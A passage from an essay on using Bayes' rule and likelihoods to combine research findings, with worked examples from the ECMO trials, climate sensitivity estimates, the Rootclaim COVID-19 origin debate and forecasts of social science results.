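The reanalysis needed little from the trial, as the last column shows. The log of the published relative risk is −0.274, and dividing the width of the interval on the log scale by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.163. These two numbers and the prior are enough to reproduce every published probability to within about one percentage point.

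The 96% in the middle row is the p-value in another form. With a flat prior and a bell-curve likelihood, the probability that a treatment does harm is half the two-sided p-value, or about 0.045 here. The 96% also depends on giving no separate probability to the hypothesis that ECMO has exactly no effect. If a reader gives that hypothesis its own probability and keeps the nearly flat prior for the alternative, the Bayes factor favours no effect by about 15 to 1, because that prior gives a one-in-four chance that ECMO cuts deaths at least a thousandfold. An effect of exactly zero is hard to believe for a treatment this invasive, so it seems better to ask whether ECMO helps or harms.

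Goligher and colleagues planned their analysis after seeing the trial's results, which they acknowledge as a weakness. But they kept the trial's original outcome and printed the results for all their priors. Such reanalyses don't usually overturn a trial's conclusion. Yarnell, Abrams and colleagues, in *Clinical trials in critical care*, reanalysed trials in critical illness and found that the Bayesian and conventional analyses agreed in most cases.

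### Pooling EOLIA with an earlier trial

An earlier British trial, CESAR, had randomly assigned 180 patients either to transfer to a single ECMO centre or to conventional care where they were. *ECMO for severe acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Combes, Peek and colleagues, 2020) pooled the patient records from both trials. By day 90, 77 of 214 patients in the ECMO groups and 103 of 215 in the control groups had died. The relative risk was 0.75 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.94, p = 0.013). Neither trial alone had shown a significant reduction in deaths.

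Someone without the patient records could have got practically the same answer. Combes and colleagues also give the total deaths by day 60, and subtracting EOLIA's deaths leaves CESAR's. The squared standard error of a log relative risk requires only the number of deaths and patients in each group. It is the sum of 1/deaths − 1/patients over the two groups.

| | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths without | Log relative risk | Standard error |
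|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOLIA | 44 of 124 | 57 of 125 | −0.251 | 0.156 |
| CESAR | 29 of 90 | 44 of 90 | −0.417 | 0.187 |
| Weighted average | | | −0.319 | 0.120 |

The average weights each trial by the inverse of its squared standard error, as in the genetic association studies. Converted back from logarithms, the average is a relative risk of 0.73, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.92. Combes and colleagues got the same figures for day 60 when they analysed the patient records.

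This weighted average is also what Bayes' rule gives with a flat prior. Suppose two trials estimate the same effect μ as x₁ and x₂, with standard errors s₁ and s₂. If each likelihood is a bell curve, the logarithm of their product is

−(x₁ − μ)²/(2s₁²) − (x₂ − μ)²/(2s₂²) = −(μ − m)²/(2v) + constant

where

1/v = 1/s₁² + 1/s₂² and m = v × (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²)

The product is another bell curve. Its centre, m, is the weighted average, and its variance, v, is the square of that average's standard error. A flat prior multiplies the curve by a constant, so the posterior has the same centre and width. A reader with a different bell-curve prior can include it in the weighted average as if it were a third trial. The strong sceptic from the earlier table, who reached 88% after EOLIA, reaches 98% after both trials.

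The calculation assumes that a bell curve approximates the likelihood function well. Near its peak, the logarithm of almost any smooth likelihood is close to a parabola, and a parabola on the log scale is a bell curve. The parabola gets steeper in proportion to the number of patients, n, so the plausible values lie within about 1/√n of the peak. The first term the parabola leaves out is cubic and also grows with n, but within that distance it is only about n × (1/√n)³, or 1/√n, so it shrinks as the trial gets larger. EOLIA was large enough for the approximation to be close. Under the exact likelihood of its death counts, the data favour the best-fitting relative risk over no effect by 3.8 to 1, and the bell curve gives 3.7 to 1.

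For trials like these, a published estimate with its standard error already lets readers do most of what Yudkowsky wants from likelihood functions. Pooling can't correct for publication bias, even with exact likelihood functions.

People who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about the treatment. Combes and colleagues rated the evidence on mortality as high in quality, whereas the guideline *An update on management of adult patients* gave ECMO only a conditional recommendation and rated the certainty as low. CESAR in particular can be interpreted in more than one way. *A rational approach on the use of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* notes that 24% of CESAR's ECMO group never received ECMO, and that 93% of that group got gentle, lung-protective ventilation, compared with 70% of the control group. Some of the benefit may have come from better ventilation.

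### When the true effect varies

The weighted average assumes that both trials measured the same effect. But CESAR tested transfer to a specialist centre, and EOLIA let control patients switch to ECMO, so the true effects may have differed. Meta-analysts call such real differences heterogeneity.

The usual way to allow for differences between trials' true effects is a random-effects model. It assumes that each trial's true effect is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that the trial estimates this effect with standard error s. Each estimate then has variance s² + τ² around μ, so each trial gets the weight 1/(s² + τ²). A larger τ widens the pooled interval and makes the weights more equal, because even a huge trial estimates only one of the possible effects.

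Combes and colleagues estimated τ as zero, but with only two trials, this is weak evidence that the effects were the same. A τ of 0.2 would mean that true relative risks typically varied by about 20% in either direction, and the gap between the two trials is only 1.3 times as likely with a τ of zero as with a τ of 0.2. If τ were 0.2, the pooled relative risk at day 60 would be 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.04, and the result would no longer be significant.

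Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, simulated this problem with 15,000 pairs of trials for each setting. When both trials had 100 patients and τ was 0.2 (for log odds ratios), the standard method estimated τ as zero in 52% of cases. It also estimated zero for four of five real pairs of trials in rare diseases, although there were good reasons to suspect heterogeneity in all five. The method treats this estimate as certain, so its intervals are too narrow. A common correction can make them far too wide. For a drug against rejection of transplanted livers in children, both trials had significant results, but the corrected interval for the combined odds ratio ran from 0 to 129.

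Friede and colleagues recommend putting a prior on τ and averaging over its values. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (Röver, 2017) describes free software for this. With one of the priors Friede and colleagues propose, which has a median of 0.34, the probability that ECMO reduces mortality on average is about 92%, compared with 99.6% if τ is zero. That prior is rather wide here because they designed it for odds ratios, which vary more than relative risks. Still, with so few trials, an assumption about τ affects the conclusion as much as a prior on the effect does, and better reporting by either trial could not have removed the need for that assumption.

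τ also doesn't measure differences between patients within a trial, so an estimate of zero doesn't rule them out. Combes and colleagues found a relative risk of 0.53 among patients with one or two failing organs and 1.00 among those with three or more. They tested several patient characteristics and found a significant difference only for this one, so it may be a chance finding. They could look for it only because they had the patient records.

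### What stops readers from combining papers

The ECMO trials were easy to combine because their death counts were easy to find. If a paper reports only that a result was "not significant", there is no estimate to average, and if papers give estimates only for significant results, the average is biased. A missing standard error is less serious when the paper gives an exact p-value rather than just "p > 0.05", because a reader can then calculate the standard error from the estimate. EOLIA's p-value of 0.09 puts its estimate of −0.274 at 1.70 standard errors below zero, so the standard error is about 0.16.

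Printed statistics can also be wrong. *Veno-Venous Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in COVID-19* gives CESAR's main result as a relative risk of 0.69, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.97 and a p-value of 0.03. An interval for a relative risk should be roughly symmetric on the log scale, so the lower limit should be about 0.49. A meta-analyst who calculated a standard error from the printed interval would give CESAR about one-nineteenth of its proper weight. Combes and colleagues' article has a similar error in its comparison of six-month mortality in CESAR's two groups, which it reports as 37% and 45%, with a p-value of 0.07. With 90 patients per group, those percentages would give a p-value of about 0.26. The 45 is probably a number of deaths printed as a percentage, because 45 deaths among 90 patients is a mortality of 50%, which would give a p-value of 0.07. Readers can catch such mistakes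 only when papers report the same result in more than one way.

Different outcomes are harder to combine. CESAR's main outcome was death or severe disability at six months, while EOLIA's was death at 60 days, and no formula converts one into the other. Combes and colleagues therefore went back to the records and counted deaths at day 90 in both trials. They couldn't do the same for complications such as bleeding, because CESAR had not reported detailed safety data. As a result, the pooled evidence covers the main benefit of ECMO much better than its harms.

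The bell curve approximation fails when events are rare. If a side effect occurs in five people in a control group and nobody in an equally large treatment group, the estimated log relative risk is minus infinity and has no usable standard error. The likelihood function can still be calculated. If the treatment halves the risk, each case has a two-thirds chance of falling in the control group, compared with one half if the treatment does nothing. The five cases favour a halved risk over no effect by (4/3)⁵, or 4.2 to 1.

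*Combining Cox Regressions Across a Heterogeneous Distributed Research Network* (2021) tests ways to combine results from four databases without sharing patient records. The databases covered many people, but few of them had the outcome under study. In two of the three examples, two of the four databases had no events in at least one group, so their results couldn't be summarized as a bell curve. In one example, the bell-curve method produced a statistically significant result that disappeared when the researchers analysed all the records together. Sharing a more flexible curve, or the value of the likelihood at a grid of points, brought the combined estimates close to those from the full records. When events are this rare, the reformers who want papers to print likelihood functions are right.

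It's harder to say how often readers run into these obstacles. Few of the biomedical papers that Chavalarias and colleagues read gave confidence intervals for all their effect sizes, but Arno and colleagues could still calculate likelihood ratios for most of the ecological results they collected. Incomplete reporting seems to be common, but a determined reader can often work around it with counts, test statistics or exact p-values. Neither survey measured how often meta-analysts had to leave out a study or how often outcomes were incompatible.

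### Counting the prior twice

If papers reported only posteriors, combining their results could become harder than it is now. Suppose two papers each use a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimates an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1. Each posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5, because the prior and the estimate get equal weight. The table shows the result of multiplying the two posteriors.

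| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two posteriors | 1 | 0.25 |
| Count the prior once and both estimates | 1.33 | 0.33 |

As with the coin, multiplying the posteriors counts the prior twice, which makes the answer too close to zero and too certain. The error grows with more papers. With ten such papers, the product still has a mean of 1, but its variance is only 0.05, so an effect of 2, the result in all ten papers, appears to be more than four standard deviations from the mean. The correct mean is 1.82. Statisticians who split a data set too large for one computer have to avoid the same mistake. The method in *Divide and Recombine for Large and Complex Data* (2018) fits a simple curve to the likelihood from each part and multiplies those curves instead of the posteriors.

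Goligher and colleagues state their priors, so a reader can remove them from the results. With the strongly sceptical prior, the posterior relative risk is 0.88, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.09. Working on the log scale, the reader can subtract the prior's weight from the posterior's and recover EOLIA's own result, a relative risk of 0.76 with a standard error of 0.16. The reader could not recover that result from the 88% probability of benefit alone.

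Priors based on earlier studies need more care. Goligher and colleagues also used a prior that drew on CESAR and two observational studies, and got a relative risk of 0.71, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.94. This is a sensible summary for a doctor who reads nothing else. But if a meta-analyst mistook it for EOLIA's result and pooled it with CESAR, she would count CESAR's patients twice, which would lower the upper limit from 0.94 to about 0.86.

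## Climate sensitivity and the origin of COVID-19: two attempts to update on a whole literature

Both ECMO trials counted deaths, so a weighted average could combine them. Often the relevant papers measure different things, and combining them requires first working out how probable each result is under each hypothesis. Climate scientists did this in 2020 to estimate how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and they halved the width of a range that had stood for four decades. A few years later, two men staked $100,000 each on a debate about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or a market. They and several others made the same kind of calculation for that question and reached opposite conclusions, with odds of hundreds to one on each side.

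### Likelihoods from physics, thermometers and ice ages

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. An American panel put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C in 1979, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, tied all the evidence to one equation:

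S = F / λ

S is the sensitivity. F is the extra heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, about 4.0 watts per square metre. λ is the extra heat that the planet sheds to space for each degree of warming. (Strictly, their S describes the warming implied by the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide, which is close to the eventual figure.)

The first line of evidence is the physics of λ. Sherwood and colleagues split λ into six feedbacks, including clouds, water vapour and the reflectivity of snow and ice, and estimated each from observations and detailed simulations. The feedbacks sum to 1.30 with a standard error of 0.44, which puts S at about 3.1 °C. Because S is inversely proportional to λ, changing λ by one standard error either way puts S at 2.3 or 4.7 °C, so the uncertainty is much larger on the high side.

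The second line of evidence is the warming of nearly 1 °C since the nineteenth century. This is good evidence against a very low sensitivity but poor evidence against a high one, because aerosol pollution has offset an unknown share of the warming. The oceans have also warmed in an uneven pattern that may have temporarily increased the heat lost to space.

The third line of evidence is past climates. About three million years ago, in the Pliocene, the air held roughly 375 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 284 before industrialization, an increase equivalent to 0.40 of a doubling. Other greenhouse gases added about 40% to the effect, and smaller ice sheets and different vegetation raised the total by another 50%, to the equivalent of 0.84 of a doubling. With a 6% allowance for slow responses, a sensitivity of 6 °C would imply 5.4 °C of warming. Chemical traces in sediments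 suggest 3 °C, with a standard error of 1 °C. If all the other inputs were known exactly, the likelihood of 6 °C would be only 0.06 of the maximum. But the Pliocene's carbon dioxide and ice sheets are not known that well, and averaging over that uncertainty raises the relative likelihood to about 0.4.

The table gives this figure for each line of evidence and lists the last ice age and the Pliocene separately. The first two rows use Sherwood and colleagues' bell-curve approximations of their results.

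| Evidence | Likelihood of 6 °C, relative to the best-fitting value |
|---|---|
| Physical processes | 0.36 |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | 0.76 |
| Last ice age | 0.35 |
| Pliocene | 0.4 |
| All four multiplied | 0.04 |

None of the four lines of evidence favours 3 °C over 6 °C by more than about 3 to 1, but together they favour it by roughly 20 to 1. They reinforce each other because their best-fitting values are close together, between about 2.5 and 3.7 °C.

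### The prior and the shared errors

Sherwood and colleagues give equal prior weight to every value of each feedback, and therefore of λ. The prior density of S then falls as 1/S², so 3 °C starts with four times the density of 6 °C. With this prior, S has a 66% chance of lying between 2.6 and 3.9 °C and a 90% chance of lying between 2.3 and 4.7 °C. A prior that is flat in S changes those ranges to 2.8–4.5 and 2.4–5.7 °C. Sherwood and colleagues find the flat prior hard to justify because it assumes that the feedbacks tend to cancel. Someone who learned more about ice would then have to become more certain about clouds, for no physical reason. They still report the flat prior's results and allow for them in their final statement that the 66% range lies within 2.3–4.5 °C.

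Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the lines of evidence are independent, as it did for genetic variants. Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that could bias two lines in the same direction, and the most serious one they found concerns the uneven warming of the oceans. If climate models misjudge the long-term pattern, the estimates from physical processes and from the historical record could both be too high. The team therefore treated part of the error in λ, with a standard error of 0.21, as common to both. This raises the standard error of the combined λ from 0.34 to 0.37 and widens the two lines' combined 90% range for S from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. The effect is small because most of the error in each line is not shared.

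Some shared mistakes would partly cancel. If aerosols cool the planet less than scientists think, estimates of S from the historical record are too high, but a similar mistake about dust would make estimates from the ice age too low. Sherwood and colleagues ignored most such cases, which if anything makes their range a little too wide. They also left out a burst of warming 56 million years ago, partly because scientists reconstruct its temperature and carbon dioxide with much the same methods they use for the Pliocene.

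As a harsher test, they removed whole lines of evidence. Without the historical record, the ice age or the Pliocene, the 90% range always stayed between 2.0 and 5.1 °C. The upper limit depends more on the physics. Without that evidence, and with the flat prior on S, it rises to 6.9 °C.

Readers who distrust this arithmetic can instead consider what would have to be true for the sensitivity to be 1.5 °C or less. Clouds would have to counteract warming, contrary to the satellite evidence. Aerosols would have to have barely cooled the planet, or the oceans would have to warm much less evenly than expected. And the estimates of past temperatures would have to be well off in both a cold period and a warm one, unless the planet responds very differently in warm climates.

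### Revisions up to 2026

Sherwood and Forest (2024) report in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* that the IPCC approximately adopted the narrower range in 2021. The most serious challenge came a year later, when Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, used the same equations with different inputs and got a median of 2.16 °C, with a 90% range of 1.55–3.2 °C. Sherwood and Forest attributed the drop mainly to his choice of a smaller correction for the ocean pattern and weaker cooling by aerosols. Lewis (2025) answered in *Comment on "Opinion"* with a breakdown of his changes. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

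| Change | Median (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Original assessment | 3.1 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Different prior, recalculated likelihoods | 3.2 | 2.3–5.05 |
| Heat trapped by carbon dioxide, and related conversions | 2.8 | 1.95–4.35 |
| Other inputs for the historical record | 2.6 | 1.85–4.1 |
| Ice age inputs | 2.5 | 1.7–3.9 |
| Pliocene inputs | 2.4 | 1.65–3.65 |
| Feedbacks, mainly clouds | 2.2 | 1.55–3.3 |
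| Ocean pattern and aerosols | 2.2 | 1.55–3.2 |

The two choices that Sherwood and Forest blamed, shown in the last row, lower the median by only 0.03 °C. Lewis adds that leaving out the historical record altogether would not have changed his median. He is clearly right, and it is hard to imagine settling the point so cleanly by arguing over verbal summaries of the literature.

Sherwood and Forest have a better argument about the width of Lewis's range. They write that an analyst who picks one of several defensible inputs and ignores the rest will be overconfident. After his first step, Lewis makes six more, and each lowers the median. None lowers it by much more than 0.4 °C, but together they cut it by a third. Lewis considers most of them uncontroversial. But his median falls outside the original 90% range, and the original median is barely inside his, so at least one of the two ranges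 is probably too narrow.

The shared model and public code have also made smaller revisions easy. Lewis found a coding error that had made one uncertainty ten times too small. The error was in the analysis of the ancient warming, which the main result left out, and the online version now corrects it. Two other papers revised the estimate without assessing the whole literature again. Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, reran the 2020 code with a new correction for the pattern of ice age cooling, which lowered the estimate. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (2026) replaces one cloud feedback and keeps everything else.

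### The Rootclaim debate

Rootclaim, a project founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, applies Bayes' rule to disputed questions and offers to bet $100,000 on its answers. It had concluded that COVID-19 probably leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Peter Miller, a programmer who had studied the question as a hobby, took the bet. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) describes the debate that followed, which took place over three long video sessions. The debaters chose the two judges together. Will van Treuren was a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses.

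Wilf's strongest initial evidence for a lab leak was that the pandemic began in Wuhan, one of the few places with a large laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses. He estimated that a natural coronavirus pandemic occurs every 20 years and has a 1.5% chance of starting in Wuhan, so the chance of one starting there in a given year is 0.075%. If the laboratory was working on such a virus, he gave it a 15% chance of escaping and a 40% chance of then causing a pandemic, or 6% overall. Dividing 6% by 0.075% gives starting odds of 80 to 1 for a leak. Later terms in his calculation reduce these odds, because the laboratory may not have had such a virus.

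Miller's strongest evidence came from the Huanan Seafood Market. The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor there, and about half of the earliest patients had some connection to it. The market sold live raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. About 1 in 10,000 residents of Wuhan worked at the market, so Miller argued that an outbreak caused by a lab leak had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing there.

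Wilf replied that this is only half of a likelihood ratio. Miller also needed the probability that a natural outbreak would first appear at that market. Wilf put it below 3%, because the first SARS virus had mostly reached people through restaurants and other food handlers. He thought a leaked virus had at least a 1% chance of first causing a noticeable cluster there, since the market was crowded and badly ventilated, and later Chinese outbreaks often began at markets. Those figures give a ratio of at most 3. Miller answered that the later outbreaks came from contaminated frozen goods, and that the virus had spread no faster in the Huanan market than elsewhere.

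The other main dispute was over the virus's genome. It contains an insertion of 12 genetic letters that forms a furin cleavage site, which helps the virus infect human airways. None of its roughly 1,500 known close relatives has one. In 2018 the Wuhan institute and American colleagues had applied for money to add such sites to bat coronaviruses. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur who argued this session for Rootclaim, also pointed out that the insertion encodes two of its amino acids with genetic sequences that are unusual for viruses. Miller replied that the funder had rejected the application, that a laboratory in North Carolina would have done the engineering, and that the institute's published lists contained no virus close enough to start from. He added that insertions of this length occur in nature and an engineer would have chosen a neater site. Deigin thought the institute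 could have had unpublished viruses, and researchers studying how pandemics arise might have preferred a natural-looking design.

Other evidence was open to both interpretations. Nobody found an infected animal at the market, which Wilf counted as 4 to 1 for a leak and both judges counted as neutral. The virus had two early lineages, and all the known market patients had the one less similar to related bat viruses. Deigin took this to mean that the virus had spread elsewhere first. Miller thought that it had jumped from animals to people twice, and noted that the first known cases of the other lineage were close to the market.

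Both judges decided for Miller. Alexander's probability of a natural origin rose from close to 50% to 90%. He collected the calculations of both debaters, both judges and another viewer, Daniel Filan, and added his own. The last column removes the market's early cases from each calculation and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Calculation by | Starting odds for a leak | First cases at the market, for a natural origin | Furin site insertion, for a leak | Final odds | Final odds without the first market cases |
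|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 80 | 2 | 20 | 533 for a leak | 1,066 for a leak |
| Miller | 4.4 | 4,000 | 5 | 5 × 10²⁰ for natural | 10¹⁷ for natural |
| Stansifer (judge) | 128 | 2,000 | 20 | 1,302 for natural | 1.5 for a leak |
| van Treuren (judge) | 165 | 1,000 | 25 | 285 for natural | 3.5 for a leak |
| Alexander | 16 | 500 | 50 | 17 for natural | 30 for a leak |
| Filan | 5 | 333 | 24 | 25 for natural | 13 for a leak |

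Five of the six results differ by a factor of about 700,000. Alexander first wrote that all six spanned 23 orders of magnitude, but that range included an enormous figure Miller had offered to mock the method, as Alexander made clear in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*.

### Why the COVID-19 odds diverged

Removing a line of evidence moved the limits of the climate range by a few tenths of a degree in most cases. Removing one item from the COVID-19 calculations, the market evidence, reverses the conclusions of both judges and both viewers. This test is a little unfair to Miller, since it removes his best evidence and leaves Wilf's. But removing the furin site insertion instead changes nobody's conclusion, and Wilf's odds still favor a leak by 27 to 1. The answer to where the virus came from depends largely on how surprising it would be for a leaked virus to first appear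 at that market.

Wilf's figure of 2 and Miller's of 4,000 rest on different ideas of how an outbreak gets noticed. There is no equation for that, and neither man had a model that could be tested against many earlier outbreaks. In climate science, a proposed sensitivity predicts a temperature for the Pliocene, so anyone who disputes the resulting likelihood has to dispute the estimates of carbon dioxide, ice sheets or temperature. Climate scientists also use judgement, especially about how uncertain their inputs are, but the physics limits how much it can change the answer.

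Extreme ratios like Miller's also need a discount for possible mistakes, as Erdil's 3,742 did. Suppose Miller's 1 in 10,000 is right if a leaked virus appears at a random place, but there is a 5% chance that markets attract early clusters so strongly that this one had a 10% chance. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0051

or about 1 in 200. Averaging over the unknowns did the same for the Pliocene, where it raised a relative likelihood from 0.06 to 0.4. It matters much more here because the original number is so small. Alexander accepts the argument but warns that it has no obvious stopping point. Someone who insists on a 1% chance of error for each of 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow will give the sunrise a probability of only 37%.

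Wilf had made such allowances for his own evidence. He thought he could have argued for a million to one on the furin site, but claimed only 20 to one. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), he complains that when the judges couldn't decide between the two sides, they in effect averaged his cautious numbers with Miller's extreme ones. This is a danger in any debate where only one side allows for error, but it doesn't explain the judges' figures for the market. The midpoint between 2 and 4,000 on a log scale is about 90, and the judges chose 2,000 and 1,000. Both also wrote that they had not relied mainly on the arithmetic. Stansifer doubted that such a calculation was appropriate, and van Treuren used his to check a conclusion he had reached by ordinary reasoning.

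Wilf also pointed out that if one fact favours a leak by 10,000 to 1 and another favours the market by 10,000 to 1, something very improbable has happened whichever hypothesis is true. A mistake in one of the ratios is usually a better explanation. Alexander lowered some of his numbers for this reason, although he noted that a virus has many features and a few will look strange by chance. The climate evidence had no such conflict, since all four lines pointed to similar values.

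Even modest ratios can produce a large error when many are multiplied together. An analyst who favours one side by a factor of 1.5 on each of 20 items will end up wrong by a factor of about 3,300. With four items, as in the climate table, the same bias produces an error of about a factor of 5. The analyst can't expect these errors to cancel if they all come from the same overall impression of the case.

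Treating related items as independent makes this worse. Alexander gives the example of two odd choices in the design of the furin site, one with a probability of 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 20. Multiplying them gives 1 in 200. But a scientist who made the first choice might well make the second, and if half of them would, the combined probability is 1 in 20. The evidence for the market has a similar weakness. Alexander multiplied 500 for the first cases by 2 for the positive samples near the wildlife stalls and by 10 for the second lineage's appearance nearby, to get 10,000. If investigators searched hardest around the market, all three numbers are too high for the same reason. Miller denied that this bias affected the earliest cases, because the authorities only began looking for market connections on 30 December. Nobody in the debate put a number on the shared error and calculated how much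 it mattered, as Sherwood and colleagues would have done.

### What the numbers were good for

Alexander concludes that applying Bayes' rule directly to a question like this doesn't work, because there is too much evidence and no reliable way to quantify it. He still partly defends the approach, because people who argue about the origin of COVID-19 without numbers disagree just as badly, and explicit ratios at least make the disagreement visible. Van Treuren similarly thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity".

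The defence has merit, because the explicit odds show where the judges and Wilf disagreed. The judges' starting odds favoured a leak more than Wilf's did, and the judges gave the furin insertion about the same weight as he did. Wilf agreed that the main dispute was over the market. If he had accepted Stansifer's factor of 2,000 for it, his own calculation would have favoured a natural origin by about 2 to 1. Research on that question could help, such as a count of where the first noticed clusters appeared in outbreaks whose source is known. But locating the disagreement does not justify quoting any of the final odds as the probability of a leak.

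Opinion has not converged since. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. That June, an advisory group to the World Health Organization found that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but the group could not rule out a leak because China had not shared the records it requested. Around the time of the debate, a panel of experienced forecasters had put the probability of a natural origin at 75%. Alexander then bet that two more years of evidence would not lead such forecasters to favour a leak. He reports in *Open Thread 446* (2026) that they still favoured a natural origin at about the same rate, and that he won $250,000.

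## Measuring how far researchers change their minds

Alexander could win his bet because forecasters had stated a probability before the new evidence came in and again later. Published research rarely includes such a record, so even a paper with a perfect likelihood function doesn't show how far it changed anyone's mind. Authors may call a result surprising, but usually nobody wrote down what they expected, and people who have seen a result tend to think they knew it all along.

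### Forecasts collected before the results

In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) noted that researchers have no systematic way to record what they believe before a study or how they update after it. They proposed collecting predictions before the results are known. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which opened in 2020, collects such predictions online. A research team posts a short description of its study and asks people to predict the main results, usually the effects of a treatment. Most surveys take 5 to 20 minutes, and a paid panel of regular forecasters answers the majority of them. The *Journal of Development Economics*, which accepts some studies based on their design, encourages the researchers running those studies to collect forecasts before they have outcome data.

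The answers depend partly on the survey's format. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, collected 772 predictions from 106 people about three trials in Africa, and randomly varied the format. Typing a number instead of moving a slider made no difference to the average prediction, nor did answering in raw units instead of standard deviations. But people whose slider ran from −0.5 to 0.5 standard deviations predicted an average effect of 0.12, while those whose slider ran from −1 to 1 predicted 0.21. Only one person with the narrow slider chose its maximum, so the limit was not cutting off higher answers. People may have taken the slider's range as a hint about which effects were plausible.

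*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which had received 53,298 forecasts. In the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in the study's own field didn't help, and confident forecasters were less accurate than hesitant ones. Experts had a much larger advantage in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues, 2026), where 127 economists and 6,200 German households predicted the results of an experiment on education policy. This may be because the households were a representative sample, whereas the platform's non-academic users choose to spend time predicting research.

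Researchers can also predict which published findings will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (2021) collects forecasts for 103 findings that large projects then tried to replicate. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) reports that surveys of experts were right 66% of the time on average, and prediction markets, in which the experts traded bets, 73%. If a market is equally accurate for findings that replicate and findings that don't, its prediction that a finding will replicate multiplies a reader's odds that it will by 2.7.

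### Making a null result informative

Forecasts make it possible to measure how strongly a null result counts against what people expected. One of the three African trials tested whether home visits in Mozambique led more households to get tested for HIV, and 73 forecasters predicted an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Suppose the trial had found an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.10. A journal might consider that result uninteresting because it is not significantly different from zero. But it would be about 9 times as likely if the true effect were zero as if it were 0.23. If the forecasters had predicted 0.05, the same result would be only 1.03 times as likely under no effect as under their prediction, which is hardly any evidence. The forecast supplies the definite alternative that Erdil thought researchers find hard to think of.

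DellaVigna and his co-authors hoped that collecting forecasts would reduce publication bias, because researchers could show that a null result contradicted what experts believed. In *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, David McKenzie and Edward Miguel count more than 50 papers that use the platform's forecasts. One of them found that housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan had no effect or a negative effect on some of the main outcomes, and most of the estimates were smaller than researchers and policy experts had predicted. It is still unclear whether such comparisons make null results easier to publish. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) note in *Predicting Social Science Results* that there is little evidence on what collecting forecasts changes.

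Evans and colleagues reviewed 104 papers with forecasts and found that results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero. Research may be more informative than ordinary significance tests suggest, or the forecasts may have been poor. In one study, researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers. Economists predicted that strangers would return 69% of the wallets without money, but they returned 39%. The economists also expected money to make little difference, but the rate rose to 57% for wallets with $13 and 66% for those with $94. These results surprised the economists, but a research team could also make its results look surprising by collecting forecasts from people who know little about the subject.

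### When the average forecast is nobody's prior

Many forecasters spend only a few minutes on a survey, so an individual answer may be little more than a guess. Averaging partly cancels careless errors, but not shared ones such as general optimism or the influence of a slider. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend shrinking the average forecast and giving more weight to people with good records, which should at least help with optimism.

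Disagreement among forecasters is harder to deal with. Suppose half of them expect an effect of zero and half expect 0.4, so the average forecast is 0.2. If the study finds an effect of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.05, the result matches the average forecast but is four standard errors away from what every forecaster expected.

The average forecast can also look far too certain. For the HIV trial, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.19 to 0.27. This interval shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion, but little about how sure anyone was of the effect. An analyst who mistook it for a prior would start with a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the imaginary null result above would lower the expected effect only from 0.23 to 0.22. The individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.18, and with a prior that wide, the same result would lower the expected effect to 0.07.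 Even that prior is probably too narrow, because each forecaster was also unsure of their own forecast.

McKenzie and Miguel suggest asking forecasters for a whole distribution and using it as a formal prior. This would be better than letting analysts pick their own priors, as both sides did in the dispute over precognition. But a paper that reported only the resulting posterior would still hide the disagreement among forecasters. It would be more useful to show the spread of forecasts and, as Dickey proposed in 1973, how the conclusion changes with the prior.

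### Psychologists before and after replications

The platform records what people believe before a study but not how they react to it. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) measured both. Psychologists read summaries of up to three published findings that large multi-laboratory projects were about to test again. For each finding, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, which McDiarmid defined as larger than 0.1 standard deviations. Twelve to eighteen months later, they read the replication results and answered again. The analysis included 1,096 of the 1,820 people who completed the first round. Most of the others, nearly 500, did not return for the second.

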